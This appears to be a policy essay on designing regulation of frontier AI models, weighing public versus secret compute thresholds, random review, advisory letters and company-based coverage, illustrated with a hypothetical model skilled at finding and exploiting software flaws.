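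A secret threshold is hardest on new companies because, unlike companies that have submitted models before, they have no past decisions from which to infer where it lies. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials applied the same threshold to everyone. Although a public threshold is easier to avoid, it is much easier to apply fairly.

American tax law is public, but the Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. An AI regulator could likewise publish the kinds of ability that matter, the test conditions, the deadlines and the consequences, while keeping the test questions secret.

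Officials could also publish the threshold and randomly select some models below it for review. If they examined one in four models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, every developer would know the odds, but none in that range could be sure of avoiding review. Random selection would also keep officials from singling out a company they disliked. Some harmless models would be reviewed unnecessarily, and about three-quarters of the dangerous ones would still go unreviewed, so a lottery would work better alongside a designation power than as a replacement for one.

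### Rules for advisory letters

Wherever an official decides whether a model meets a trigger, developers will ask for that decision in advance and in writing. The Canadian letters of advice failed mainly because officials kept poor records. An AI regulator would have less excuse for this, since it would probably write a few dozen letters a year instead of thousands.

The company with the run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP might receive a letter stating that its model falls below a cyber-capability trigger because the company removed attack code from the training data. The letter should identify the model version, its compute and how the company counted it, the data removed, the test conditions and the score. It should also give reasons, which auditors could rarely find in the Canadian files, and set conditions, such as no further training above a stated amount and no publication of the weights without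 a new letter. It should not rely on a filter that the company could switch off, for much the same reason that the court in *People Over Wind* refused to count protective measures at screening.

Three months later, the company trains the model on a large body of software and connects it to a debugging tool. Either change could bring the hacking skill back, so either should reopen the letter. An expiry date would help if the model stayed the same but somebody published a better way to draw out its abilities, a case the reopening rule would miss. The company would have to repeat the test after, say, twelve months. Under either rule, the company could not take back weights it had already published, so officials should demand a wider safety margin before approving an open release.

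Follow-up checks catch false or mistaken figures only if the regulator does enough of them. If it retests one letter in five each year at random, a letter with a wrong figure has about an even chance of going undetected for three years. If it retests half, the chance falls to one in eight. With a few dozen letters, testing half seems affordable.

A second reviewer, who took no part in the negotiation, should read the file and be able to refuse the letter. That reviewer would presumably have sent back the Manitoba letter that officials wrote before they had judged the plan. The second review might add a week or two. It would achieve little if both officials answered to a superior who wanted the deal.

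Other regulators commonly publish their rulings and advice. The Internal Revenue Service publishes its letter rulings to taxpayers with the names removed, and the Federal Trade Commission does the same with much of its staff's informal advice on merger notification. Removing names would do little to conceal identities in an industry with about a dozen frontier developers. An AI regulator could instead publish the developer's name, the trigger, the outcome, the conditions and the expiry date, and redact the model's size, its data and its exact score. If the model is unreleased, the regulator could delay publication until launch. An independent reviewer should check the redactions, because developers will want to redact as much as possible.

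In return, the letter should bind the regulator until it expires, as long as the stated facts remain true. The Commerce Department's old opinions about cloud software gave companies no such protection.

### One model under three designs

Suppose the model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP finds and exploits software flaws about as well as the best models on the market. Its developer may be a large company that spends $3 billion a year on AI, or a small one that spends $200 million. For comparison, the table also includes two models with little hacking skill. It uses a company-based threshold of $1 billion a year in AI spending.

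| Model | Compute line at 10^25 | Compute line with designation power | Company-based coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hacker, large developer | Outside | Inside if officials designate it | Inside from the start |
| Strong hacker, small developer | Outside | Inside if officials designate it | Outside |
| Weak hacker at 1.05 × 10^25, small developer | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Translation model at 10^24, large developer | Outside | Outside unless officials designate it | Inside |

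If the rule has only a compute threshold, the developer has no duty to tell anyone about the hacking skill, and officials may first hear of it from a victim. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 would cover this model but also many harmless ones, and another developer could avoid it by stopping at 4.9 × 10^24. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would produce the same result for both companies, because the model used less than a tenth of the compute set by the Act's threshold.

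How well a designation power works depends on how soon officials learn about a model. If outside experts need two months to notice it and officials need three more to decide, customers will have had the model for five months before any decision. The legal standard also matters, because a test of general ability, like the EU's, is better suited to a model that is good at everything than to one that is outstanding only at hacking. If developers had to report every training run above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and each resulting model were then given a fixed cyber test, officials would have a score before release.

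Under company-based coverage, the large developer can't avoid its duties by trimming, splitting or distilling, and it has duties for the translation model too. The small developer has none, although its model is just as dangerous. Lawmakers could add a designation power for such cases, but officials would again have to discover the model, and a small developer that didn't have to give notice or take a test would have little reason to tell them about it.
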